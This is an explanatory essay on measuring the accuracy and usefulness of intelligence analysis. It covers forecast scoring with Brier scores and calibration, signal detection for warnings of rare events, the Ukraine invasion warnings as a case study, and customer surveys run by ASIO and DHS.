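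### What the Canadian scores showed

The Canadian reports came from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Barnes, their manager, had them give each forecast a number on a nine-point scale that ran from 0/10 to 10/10. As Mandel explains in Policy Options, analysts used the numbers as a reminder of what their words were supposed to mean, but the finished reports omitted the numbers. Managers reviewed the forecasts and other experts often commented on drafts, so the scores measure the division's work more than any one person's. Two experts from outside the division each coded the outcomes of a different set of forecasts. They also both coded a shared set of 50, and agreed on 90% of those.

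The Brier score was 0.074, with a calibration error of 0.016, resolution of 0.182 and outcome uncertainty of 0.240. In 94% of cases, the forecasts rated the actual outcome as more likely than not. Mandel and Barnes also measured discrimination as the chance that analysts had rated a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing at random would score 0.5, and the division scored 0.94. Senior analysts scored somewhat higher (0.951) than junior ones (0.909).

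The vague forecasts don't change the result much. When the researchers gave partial scores to unclear outcomes, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they instead counted every "could" and "might" as 50%, it rose to 0.097. The second test is fairly lenient on the analysts, because a customer who read "might" as 80% could have got a much worse forecast.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were typically off by about 13 percentage points, mostly because they were too close to 50%. The analysts were most underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policymakers and on harder questions, where people are usually overconfident.

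An agency can partly correct underconfidence after the fact. Mandel and Barnes raised the odds in each forecast to the power of 2.2, so a 75% forecast, with odds of 3 to 1, became about 11 to 1, or 92%. This cut the typical error to about 4 points, but they chose the power to fit the same forecasts they tested it on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. A simpler version, which kept to the division's nine-point scale, did nearly as well. But it turned every 90% forecast into a certainty, and a customer who hears that an event is certain may not plan for the alternative. Also, customers who have learned to treat an underconfident agency's forecasts as more certain than stated would be adjusting forecasts that had already been corrected.

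The researchers suggest that analysts hedge because they have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, removed most of that pressure by asking 70 Canadian analysts about the populations of cities. The analysts were overconfident when they estimated a range and underconfident when they answered true or false, so they are not cautious about everything. After an online course of three to four hours, their ranges were better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident in their true-or-false answers. The course had apparently just made them less confident. An agency that buys such training without first scoring its own forecasts could therefore make an existing bias worse.

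*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about ten years of this Canadian research and found that forecasts were highly accurate and underconfident, whether or not the analysts had assigned numerical probabilities themselves. But accuracy fell substantially if customers relied on their own interpretation of the analysts' probability terms.

A case from 1961 shows how large that loss can be. Friedman, Baker and colleagues report that US military planners privately gave the Bay of Pigs plan about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this as "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, so the planners' 30% forecast would score 0.09. If Kennedy took "fair" to mean 60%, the forecast he received would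 score 0.36.

### Whether the questions were easy

Mandel and Barnes compared their results with Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. The best forecasters' predictions in that study explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes. The Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76%, calculated by dividing their resolution by the outcome uncertainty.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, reply that the two sets of forecasts are too different to compare. Many of the older forecasts covered five years or more, and the experts made them anonymously. Nearly all the Canadian forecasts (96%) covered less than a year, and the analysts were accountable for them. Tetlock and Mellers had just won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research. Over similar time frames, the tournament's best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the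 Canadian analysts.

Difficulty affects the score even when skill is the same. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in Phoenix and 30% of days in St. Louis. A forecaster who knows only these base rates will score 0.09 in Phoenix and 0.21 in St. Louis. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which could mean that the analysts were very good or that the answers were obvious. Experts had classed 55% of the questions as "harder", but Tetlock and Mellers ask what the experts were comparing them with, and point out that classing them after the event invites hindsight bias.

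A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), answers part of this objection. It covered 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used words that the researchers could turn into numbers. These again showed very good calibration and discrimination, and some underconfidence. Headline judgements, which should address the important questions, scored as well as the rest, whereas they would probably have scored worse if easy topics explained the good results. Forecasts within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which analysts presumably found easy, were no better calibrated than the others and discriminated less well.

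These tests make it unlikely that the good average came from a mass of trivial forecasts. They don't show how someone else would have done on the same questions, so the comparison between studies remains weak. The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, were too vague to code. If all of these had been counted as 50% probabilities, the forecasts as a whole would still have beaten various guessing strategies by a wide margin, but customers had to interpret the vague ones at the time.

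The 76% figure also depends on how analysts word their forecasts. Suppose an analyst knows only that coups are rare and gives each of 100 countries a 2% chance of one. Two coups happen. The analyst has shown no ability to tell the countries apart, so the resolution is zero. Now suppose the analyst words half of the forecasts as "there will be no coup", gives those 98%, and one coup happens in each half. The Brier score is still 0.0196, but the analyst now appears to explain 92% of the variation, because many of the "no coup" forecasts came true. The Canadian set contained forecasts that things would happen and forecasts that they wouldn't, so some of its 76% may come from wording. An evaluator can avoid the problem by rewording every forecast as a departure from the status quo before scoring it.

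### Analysts against a prediction market

A better test of skill is to compare an agency's forecasts with someone else's on the same questions. Stastny and Lehner compared forecasts in US intelligence reports with those of a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in possible answers and the price serves as a joint forecast. This market ran inside the US intelligence agencies and used points instead of money. It had thousands of participants, several hundred of whom took part regularly.

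The researchers drew 99 questions from 41 highly regarded reports. Because the reports contained few usable probabilities, the researchers had five experienced analysts read them and estimate the probability each one implied. These estimates missed the outcome by 0.416 on average, while the market missed by 0.302.

The market had newer information because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. If this explained its advantage, the advantage should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for the longest. Letting the readers take recent events into account reduced their error only to 0.394.

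*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) argues that the study did not really measure the reports. Readers gave their own forecast before reading each report, and people can't easily disregard a number they have written down. These forecasts correlated at 0.52 with what the readers said the reports implied. The paper also recalculates the results as Brier scores.

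| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| What readers said the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, allowing for recent events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

Five people working alone did about as well as the market, so the results give little support to the idea that crowds forecast better than experts. Mandel adds that market participants choose their questions and get regular feedback, which report writers don't. He proposes giving the same questions to both groups, with some analysts expressing probabilities in the words in ICD 203 and others in numbers.

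His criticism is strong, but the correlation of 0.52 doesn't prove that readers substituted their own views, because a well-informed reader and a well-informed report should often agree. If experienced analysts can't work out what a report predicts, ministers probably can't either. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates of what the report implied differed by at least 50 percentage points.

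Neither the market nor the reports did well against the simple rule of answering 25% to every question. The calibration figures that Stastny and Lehner give imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so this rule would have had a Brier score of about 0.15. The comparison with Mandel's figures is rough, because he counted a question more than once if it had several readers. Both the market and the reports expected far more events to happen than did. Of the 24 events that the reports seemed to rate at around 70%, only eight happened, and of the 15 that the market rated at around that level, only four did.

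This result is much worse than the Canadian one. The researchers thought their questions were unusually hard, but they picked passages that would make good questions, while the Canadian study covered every forecast that could be scored. An agency that wants to know its typical accuracy should score every forecast it can, or at least those in a random sample of its reports.

### Whether better reasoning goes with better forecasts

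In a 2025 article in RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies*, Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide compared tradecraft marks with forecast accuracy in the Dutch armed forces. They started with 248 reports that trainee analysts had written on real security questions. Only 105 were usable, largely because 92 described a situation without predicting anything. They marked the 105 usable reports against seven of the nine ICD 203 standards and then checked the predictions.

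Reports with higher marks were more likely to have predicted correctly whether the event would happen, but the marks were only weakly related to the accuracy of the stated probabilities. Many trainees had answered "50-50", and their reports received significantly lower marks than those with successful predictions.

The study gives the assumption behind ICD 203 only limited support, because the writers were beginners who used only public sources, and differences in difficulty between their questions could explain part of the link. The result on 50-50 forecasts is more immediately useful. It suggests that these forecasts often reflect weak work rather than evenly balanced evidence, and a manager can look for them before the report goes out.

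### The case for keeping score

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, reply to the usual objections to scoring forecasts. One objection is that a probabilistic forecast can never be wrong. They reply that an evaluator who scores enough forecasts can still tell skill from luck. Another is that every intelligence question is unique. They answer that this is why agencies need scores, because if the same question came up repeatedly, officials could look up how often the event happened and wouldn't need an analyst's judgement.

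Evaluators can also score forecasts that agencies express in words rather than numbers. They can check whether events that analysts called "likely" happened more often than those they called "unlikely", or calculate a Brier score using the midpoint of the probability range assigned to each term. To allow for difficulty, independent raters could sort questions by how predictable such events usually are. Doing this before the outcomes are known would avoid judging difficulty in hindsight, though raters would still find it hard to estimate how predictable an event is.

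Cost is a weak reason not to score intelligence estimates. Abbot Smith, a US intelligence official, once guessed that scoring nearly twenty years of estimates would mean going through at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser calculate that four people could keep up by each scoring one judgement a day. That pace requires weekend work, because 25,000 judgements over twenty years is 1,250 a year, and four people working 250 days a year would score only 1,000. But even ten people would cost very little compared with the tens of billions of dollars the United States spends on intelligence each year.

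Scoring forecasts would benefit both analysts and their agencies. An analyst who is usually right but gets one big question wrong currently has no scores to show how good their other forecasts were. Managers may instead judge people by how many reports they publish, which discourages analysts from delaying a report to question an assumption. In a 2010 survey by the CIA's inspector general, 51% of employees who had left or were thinking of leaving cited a lack of recognition for their work. For agencies, scores would put failures in context. When members of Congress held hearings on why the agencies hadn't foreseen the Arab Spring, the agencies had no scores from other years to compare with that failure.

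### Why most agencies still don't

As recently as 2021, Mandel and Irwin wrote that most intelligence organisations did not track their accuracy. This is partly because analysts seldom use numbers and nobody has the job of recording outcomes. *How to track and share forecasting performance* (van Gelder, 2019) uses FiveThirtyEight as a model of a forecaster that publishes its record. But election forecasts can be checked against a clear result, while many intelligence questions have no clear answer, and rewording them to have one can lose much of what the analyst meant.

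Attitudes matter at least as much. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) found that many people in US intelligence resisted scientific measurement and preferred critical reviews by experts. In other complex fields, experts have often drawn lessons from such reviews that measurement later showed to be wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite the sociologist Rob Johnston, who thinks people resist because a programme to improve performance implies that performance needs improving.

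Managers also have reason to fear how politicians would use the scores. According to Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, politicians blame agencies for missing an event and later for raising a false alarm, and the agencies respond with symbolic reforms. Tetlock and Mellers propose that rival parties agree on measures of accuracy open enough to reassure both sides that nobody has politicised the estimates. Without such an agreement, a poor score would be one more thing to fight over. The parties could also dispute the Brier score itself, because it penalises missing a war and wrongly predicting one equally.

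### Publishing scores without the secrets

Secrecy gives agencies another reason not to publish their scores. The Dutch researchers note that adversaries could learn from the scores how good an agency is and partly what it is interested in, and that a low score would invite public criticism. Only the first two are security concerns, and an agency can largely address them by leaving out the subjects of its forecasts.

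Canada has shown that intelligence forecasts can be scored publicly without being disclosed. Its government published a technical report, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), with results for 1,422 forecasts. A public dataset, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), covers 1,514 forecasts from a later study. For each one, it gives the probability, the outcome and the Brier score, along with the analyst's level of experience and ratings of the question's difficulty and importance. Outsiders can use this to recalculate every score. The dataset leaves out the forecasts themselves, so a foreign government can't tell which of them, if any, concern it.

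Without the text of the forecasts, outsiders also can't tell whether a coder was too generous, whether the agency left out its worst forecasts, or whether "no coup" forecasts inflated the measure of skill. Someone with access to the files would have to compare a random sample of scores with the original reports.

Publication would also give agencies a reason to make easy forecasts. The Brier score rewards honesty about a given question, but analysts could still choose easy questions. The agency in the worked example could add 100 forecasts at 99% that were bound to come true and halve its score, from 0.058 to 0.029, without forecasting any better. To prevent this, customers or independent reviewers could choose some of the questions in advance, and the agency could publish its score on those separately.

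## Scoring warnings of rare events

An analyst who puts the chance of an attack on an embassy this month at 5% has made a forecast. To issue a warning, someone must also decide that 5% is high enough to alert the ambassador. That decision needs its own score, because mistakes about rare events barely affect the Brier score. If attacks happen in 10 months out of 1,000, an analyst who always gives a 0% chance will score 0.01, which is almost perfect, despite missing every attack. Customers also act on warnings, and an effective response can prevent the event and make the warning look wrong.

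### The four outcomes

*Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) recommends that agencies borrow a method that grew out of wartime work on detecting aircraft by radar. The evaluator assigns each occasion when the agency could have issued a warning to one of four categories.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency warns | Hit | False alarm |
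| Agency stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of real events that the agency warned of, or hits ÷ (hits + misses). The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that drew a warning, or false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences). An agency that warned at random would have equal rates, so the gap between the two rates measures an agency's skill.

Correct silence is the hardest cell to fill. Agencies don't write monthly reports on every country where nothing is about to happen, so the evaluator has to list the countries and months the agency was watching and then check which ones had warnings. The public also ignores these cases. McClelland points out that nobody gets credit when the United States doesn't invade a country that has no banned weapons.

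### Why most warnings are false

Suppose an agency watches for attacks over 1,000 country-months (one country watched for one month), and 10 of them contain an attack. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Silence | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 warnings, or about 7%, come true. A critic could fairly report that 93% of the agency's warnings are false, and readers might confuse that figure with the false-alarm rate, which is 10%. The two differ because the agency has 990 chances to raise a false alarm and only 10 to score a hit.

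The warnings are still useful. The chance of an attack is about 7% in a month with a warning and about 0.2% in a month without one, compared with 1% overall. Counting correct answers would hide this, because the agency is right in 899 of the 1,000 months, while an agency that never warned would be right in 990.

Catching more attacks does little to raise the share of warnings that come true. If the agency caught all 10 attacks, that share would rise only to 9%. If it instead cut its false-alarm rate to 1%, the share would rise to about 45%. Even very good detectors give mostly false warnings when the event is rare. McClelland's example is a drug test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. In a company where 2% of staff use drugs, only 28% of those who test positive are users.

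Rare events also give an evaluator little data. An agency that warned of eight out of ten attacks could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so an evaluator would need many years of records, or data on several similar kinds of event, to tell a good agency from a mediocre one.

### Choosing when to warn

Whether a 5% chance deserves a warning depends on what a response costs and how much it would save. If *p* is the probability of the event, *C* the cost of responding and *L* the loss that the response would avert, a warning is worthwhile when

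*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If extra guards cost $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, the agency should warn whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%. If they would prevent a $100 million loss, it should warn whenever the chance is above 1%.

The next table shows the agency from the example at three thresholds, which differ in how much evidence it requires before it warns. Its skill is the same at all three. Each response costs $1 million, and the last three columns give the net benefit over the 1,000 country-months for three sizes of averted loss.

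| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Warnings that come true | Averts $20m | Averts $100m | Averts $500m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 94.5% | 30% | 3% | −$117m | $639m | $4,419m |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 7% | $53m | $693m | $3,893m |
| High | 42% | 1% | 30% | $70m | $406m | $2,086m |

Each of the three thresholds is best for one size of loss. When an attack would be catastrophic, the best policy produces warnings that are false 97% of the time. These calculations assume that customers respond to every warning and that the response always works. They also leave out the damage that false alarms do to an agency's credibility, which can be large.

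To compare agencies that use different thresholds, McClelland suggests a measure called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the middle threshold, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(10%) is −1.28, so *d*′ is about 2.1. The other two rows give the same value. The measure assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve both when an attack is coming and when it isn't, and that the two curves have the same spread. An evaluator who has the analysts' probabilities can avoid this assumption by calculating the hit rate and false-alarm rate at every possible threshold.

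A grader also has to know who chose the threshold. If a minister asked to hear about any threat with a probability above 1%, many false alarms will result from that request, and the grader should check only whether analysts followed it. If analysts lowered the threshold themselves to avoid blame, the agency is responsible for the false alarms. Customers usually know better than analysts how much harm a false alarm or a missed threat would do, so it makes sense for them to set the threshold, in writing and before the period under review.

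Analysts who have no written threshold for issuing a warning may set one in reaction to the latest scandal. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, judged that an approaching Iraqi jet was not hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first mistake probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm. Two incidents can't prove that, but experiments show that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of errors change. McClelland also suspects that terrorism analysts in US intelligence have learned to avoid misses, while weapons analysts, after Iraq, have learned to avoid false alarms. If so, a grader who compared the two groups by their false alarms alone would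 mostly be measuring the effects of different scandals.

### The Political Instability Task Force

The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, has published a warning record that includes hits, misses, false alarms and correct all-clears. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a statistical model that estimates two years ahead which countries are at risk of civil war, the collapse of a democracy or similar upheavals. The model uses only four facts about a country: its regime type, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates heavily against a minority. Regime type matters most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions as in full autocracies.

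To test the model, the researchers imagined an analyst who ranked the world's countries by risk each year, using only earlier data to set the weight of each factor. They counted each country in the riskiest fifth as a prediction of instability. The results for 1995 to 2004 cover 1,246 country-years.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riskiest fifth (warning) | 18 | 233 |
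| Everyone else (silence) | 3 | 992 |

The hit rate was 86% and the false-alarm rate was 19%. About 7% of the warnings (18 of 251) came true. The model classified 81% of country-years correctly, compared with 98% for someone who never predicted instability.

A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. The riskiest tenth of the rankings, about 125 country-years, contained 14 of the 21 onsets, for a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%. About 11% of these warnings came true. Because *d*′ is similar at both thresholds (1.9 for the riskiest fifth and 1.8 for the riskiest tenth), the choice between them depends mostly on the consequences of each kind of error. Issuing warnings for the riskiest fifth instead of the riskiest tenth catches four more onsets but adds about 126 warnings. That is worthwhile only if acting on a correct warning prevents a loss more than 30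 times the cost of a response. When Goldstone and colleagues built the model, they set the threshold to balance the two error rates, which kept the choice from being arbitrary but did not account for the consequences of the errors.

Some of the 233 false alarms may have been early rather than wrong. The test counted a warning as correct only if instability began in the year the warning covered, so a country flagged each year until it collapsed three years later would have added several false alarms. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. Evaluators therefore need to decide before scoring how long a warning has to come true, or an agency could wait for almost any warning to do so.

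The test was also not fully independent, because the researchers had picked the four factors using data up to 2003, which covers most of the test period. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues later found in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) that the model predicted best in those same test years and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which took place in autocracies that the model rates as fairly safe, explain only part of the decline. An agency's hit rate from ten years ago may likewise be a poor guide to the accuracy of its warnings today.

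### Warnings that prevent the event

The model's warnings probably had little effect on the countries concerned, since the researchers calculated most of them afterwards. An agency's warnings can change events, which the National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) lists among the barriers to learning in intelligence work, because such predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. A warning of war could lead a neighbour to mobilise and so provoke the war, which would give the agency an undeserved hit. The more common worry is that a successful response makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

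If customers act on the agency's 8 correct warnings in the earlier example and stop 5 of the attacks, the evaluator sees 3 hits, 2 misses and 104 false alarms, and the apparent hit rate drops from 80% to 60%. If they stop all 8, it drops to zero. But an agency could abuse this argument by claiming to have prevented every attack it warned of that didn't happen. In this example, the claim would be right about 5 of the 104 apparent false alarms and wrong about the other 99.

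An evaluator can partly score a warning by checking the signs that analysts cited. If they warned of an attack because an army was calling up reservists and moving field hospitals to the border, the evaluator can check whether the reservists and hospitals were really there. This exposes warnings that rested on bad reporting, but it doesn't reveal what the army meant to do. The Russian build-up before the invasion of Ukraine was real, but The Insider's *Западные спецслужбы убедились, что Путин собирается напасть на Украину, по радиоперехватам*, a Russian-language account of those months, reports that Germany and France thought it was a bluff to put pressure on Ukraine.

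Recording what customers did after each warning also helps. In the example, if customers responded to only 15 of the 104 warnings that no attack followed, they prevented at most 15 attacks. The true hit rate is then between 60% (if they prevented none) and 90% (if they prevented all 15). Without that record, the upper limit would be 98%. The range is still wide, but it is less misleading than a single figure that counts every prevented attack as an error.

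Captured documents or defectors sometimes provide evidence of the adversary's plans later. A signed order that the adversary cancelled after the response would strongly suggest that the warning was right. A plan without an order is much weaker evidence, because armies prepare for many wars they never decide to fight. As with ordinary forecasts, someone other than the warning's author should decide whether this evidence changes the score.

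A warning from spring 2021 shows how hard the question can be. Russian troops massed near Ukraine, and President Biden, alarmed by the intelligence, called Vladimir Putin and proposed a summit. This call seemed to defuse the threat, according to *How CIA and MI6 warned of Russian invasion*, the Ukrainian site Censor.NET's summary of a Guardian investigation. In September the troops began to build up again, and five months later they invaded. Biden's offer may have delayed an attack, or Putin may not have planned one that spring. A grader without access to Russian records should mark the case as unresolved.

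### The warning before the invasion of Ukraine

By autumn 2021 American and British intelligence had become convinced that Russia might launch a full-scale invasion. According to NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming*, the CIA and Britain's MI6 sent official memos to Kyiv at the end of October, almost four months before the attack. The agencies made several separate judgements, though the public often remembers them as one correct warning, and each needs its own score. The table below scores five of them on what officials knew by June 2022.

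| Judgement | What happened | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia would invade | It invaded on 24 February 2022 | Hit |
| Putin would underestimate Ukrainian resistance | He did | Hit, if a dated report confirms it |
| Kyiv would fall within days | Ukraine held the city | False alarm |
| Russia would launch major cyberattacks | It attacked Ukrainian networks, but less than the agencies expected | Unresolved |
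| Russia might use chemical weapons | It had not | None, because "might" gives no probability |

Most of these outcomes come from *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022). The second hit rests on a claim that Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, made after the invasion (The Washington Times, 2022). It needs a dated report to support it, because officials' recollections are a poor substitute. In March 2022 Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment on my part". In May he said that the intelligence agencies as a whole had never judged that Ukrainians lacked the will to fight. Both statements may be true, but only the original reports could show what the agencies told their customers.

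The warning about cyberattacks may have worked. Haines told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2022) that officials had held more than 90 engagements with over 10,000 partners about the Russian threat and had given companies lists of weaknesses to look for. But when the committee's chairman asked why larger attacks hadn't come, she didn't credit these defences. She suggested that Russia may have worried about collateral damage, wanted to keep its access to Ukrainian networks for spying, or feared escalation with the United States. An evaluator could use the record of the response to leave open whether the warning worked, but shouldn't count the absence of larger attacks as a success.

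The same excuse doesn't work for the prediction about Kyiv. American weapons and training helped Ukraine, but analysts already knew about the pre-war help when they predicted a quick defeat, and much of the rest arrived after Kyiv had survived the first few days. The analysts had overestimated the Russian army. Merchant and Lee report that some may have relied too heavily on counting its equipment, even though its poor morale and lack of experienced sergeants were well known.

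Averaging the five scores would be a mistake, because customers used the judgements for different decisions. The correct warning of an invasion allowed governments to alert their allies, while the wrong forecast about Kyiv affected what help they prepared. According to The Insider, the American and British services planned to support partisans under a Ukrainian government in exile. Senator Angus King said that with a better prediction the United States could have done more to help Ukraine earlier. A grader who recorded only the correct invasion warning would miss the more harmful error about Kyiv.

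A service that predicted a Russian invasion every month would have scored the same hit, so it helps to compare services that faced the same question. Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, flew to Kyiv on the evening before the invasion, although the United States, Britain and Poland already had information about specific orders to attack. Polish intelligence had to drive him out. The American and British services clearly did better than the German one.

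Many of the people who most needed the warning didn't believe it. President Zelensky dismissed it for months, partly because he feared an economic panic. Several European governments cited the false claims about Iraq as a reason for doubt, and one foreign minister told the US secretary of state that he had believed the Americans in 2003. The invasion warning still counts as a hit, but the false alarm about Iraq 19 years earlier had made it less useful.

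## Asking the customers

An evaluator who only graded an agency's reasoning and scored its forecasts would not have learned that several governments distrusted the warning about Ukraine. To find out whether an agency's work is useful, an evaluator has to ask the people who receive it or look at what they did with it.

### Four ways to find out

| Instrument | How it works | What it can show | What it misses |
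| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback form | Each product ends with a few questions | Which products readers found clear, timely or relevant | Readers who don't reply |
| Annual survey | The main customers all get the same questions once a year | How opinion changes over time | Which products shaped the opinion |
| Structured interview | An interviewer puts the same questions to each customer and follows up the answers | Why a product helped or didn't | Typical opinion, if there are only a few interviews |
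| Records of use | Staff log who opened a product, who requested it and which decision papers cite it | Use, without relying on memory or manners | Whether the product changed anyone's mind |

Some records of use are better evidence than others that a report was useful. An official can open a report without reading it, and an aide can cite one to support a decision the minister has already made. A request for a follow-up briefing is stronger evidence, because busy people don't usually ask for more of something they found useless.

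Graders who apply ICD 203 judge a report's relevance from its text, but only the customer knows what decision they faced at the time. Surveys of an agency's own staff can't supply this information either, because analysts know whether someone pressured them but not what happened to the report after it left the agency. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51* describes a bill that includes one such survey, a yearly one on analytic objectivity.

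### ASIO's annual survey

The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the country's domestic security service, surveys its main customers every year and publishes some of the results. In 2023–24, ASIO (2024) sent its questionnaire to 55 key stakeholders and got 39 replies (71%). All 55 were federal bodies or state law enforcement partners that often received its advice and acted on it. Respondents rated the advice from 1 to 9, gave examples of how they had used it, and suggested how it could have more impact.

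| Rating | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Low (1–3) | The advice gave little or no context and did not influence the customer's decisions |
| Medium (4–6) | It gave context, was relevant and practical, and influenced decisions |
| High (7–9) | It was timely, relevant, practical and focused, gave the customer options, and directly shaped decisions |

Written definitions are better than a bare scale, because two customers who choose 7 should mean roughly the same thing. But each definition combines several questions. A customer who got excellent context but decided on other grounds doesn't fit any of the three definitions. Correct advice that nothing can be done also can't easily earn a high rating.

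The next table gives the share of customers who reported a high impact, with the share who reported at least a medium impact in brackets.

| Advice | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage and foreign interference, for operations | – (89%) | 80% (92%) | 68% (96%) | 100% (100%) |
| Espionage and foreign interference, for policy | – (100%) | 73% (97%) | 64% (95%) | 88% (100%) |
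| Counter-terrorism, for operations | 58% (93%) | 84% (100%) | 78% (96%) | 71% (100%) |
| Counter-terrorism, for policy | 56% (100%) | 71% (100%) | 63% (100%) | 71% (94%) |

In 2022–23 ASIO's target was for 80% of customers to report a high impact, and all four results fell short. The next year the target was for 90% to report a medium or high impact, and all four results met it. The 2022–23 results would have met this target too. In the two counter-terrorism results from the second year, 71% of customers reported a high impact, which is below the earlier 80% target.

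ASIO may have had good reasons for the change, since it's a lot to expect one agency's advice to directly shape the decisions of four in five customers. It has also raised targets, including the one for espionage, which went from 70% medium in 2020–21 to 80% high two years later. Still, "achieved" means little when the agency sets and changes the target. The percentages are more informative, and ASIO deserves some credit for printing four years of them side by side.

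Small changes in the percentages don't mean much either. If 39 people answered the question on counter-terrorism operations in both years, the fall from 78% to 71% came from about three of them. The rise from 68% to 100% for espionage is too big to dismiss this way, though it could partly reflect a change in who replied.

ASIO still used the measure in its May 2026 budget statement, which sets no target percentage. The expected result for 2025–26 is that the advice "had impact" on customers' decisions, and ASIO rated this as on track to be "Achieved".

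### Homeland Security's feedback forms

The Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) in the US Department of Homeland Security sends products to the department's own agencies, state and local police, and private companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, examined how I&A measures its effectiveness. GAO's *DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis* (2023) describes a voluntary form at the end of each finished product. Customers rate the product's usefulness, relevance, timeliness and responsiveness on five-point scales, and tick how they might use it. They can also describe in their own words a situation in which they would use it, and anything they expected to find but didn't.

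In the 2022 fiscal year, 89% of those who filled in the form were "very satisfied" or "somewhat satisfied" with the product's usefulness. The customers GAO's auditors interviewed were less positive. I&A intends its products to be actionable, but only three of the eight Homeland Security agencies interviewed, and none of the seven state and local customers, indicated that they were.

If 89% of state and local customers really found the products actionable, the chance that none of seven randomly chosen customers did would be about one in five million. A product can be useful without being actionable, and the seven interviewees may be unusual, but the gap is far too wide to take the 89% at face value. The forms may also give too much weight to customers who like I&A's work, because they can fill one in for every product.

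In the interviews, customers also explained their opinions, which they can't do with a rating. I&A could act on any of their complaints. One police customer thought I&A hadn't written the products for front-line staff, and another thought they weren't specific to the local area. Officials from one industry said I&A repeated what they got from other intelligence agencies, and officials from another said the products' classification made them hard to share.

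I&A made little use of the answers it did collect. It wanted to learn about its customers' interests from the forms, but every question was about the attached product, and nobody had checked whether the forms worked as intended. The law also requires the department to report each year to two congressional committees on what customers said and what it changed as a result. I&A sent no such report after 2017. Its officials told GAO that nobody had told them to write one, and they started a new report in February 2023, after the auditors had asked.

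The office's other measures had a similar problem. It had 16 strategic goals and 13 performance measures, but 11 of the goals, including the one on privacy and civil liberties, had no matching measure. To track its partnerships, for example, it calculated the share of products sent to partners, which does not show whether the partnerships had grown stronger. The department agreed with all of GAO's recommendations, which included reviving the report to Congress and checking whether the feedback meets I&A's needs.

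### The people who don't reply

Suppose an agency sends a form to 200 recipients. Forty reply, and 36 of them are satisfied, so the agency reports 90% satisfaction. Nobody knows what the other 160 think. If none of them are satisfied, the true figure is 36 out of 200, or 18%. If all of them are, it is 196 out of 200, or 98%. In general,

lowest possible figure = response rate × reported satisfaction

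highest possible figure = lowest possible figure + share who didn't reply.

An agency might instead quote a margin of error of about eight points either way, which the standard formula gives for 40 people out of 200. But the formula assumes a random sample, and these 40 people chose to respond.

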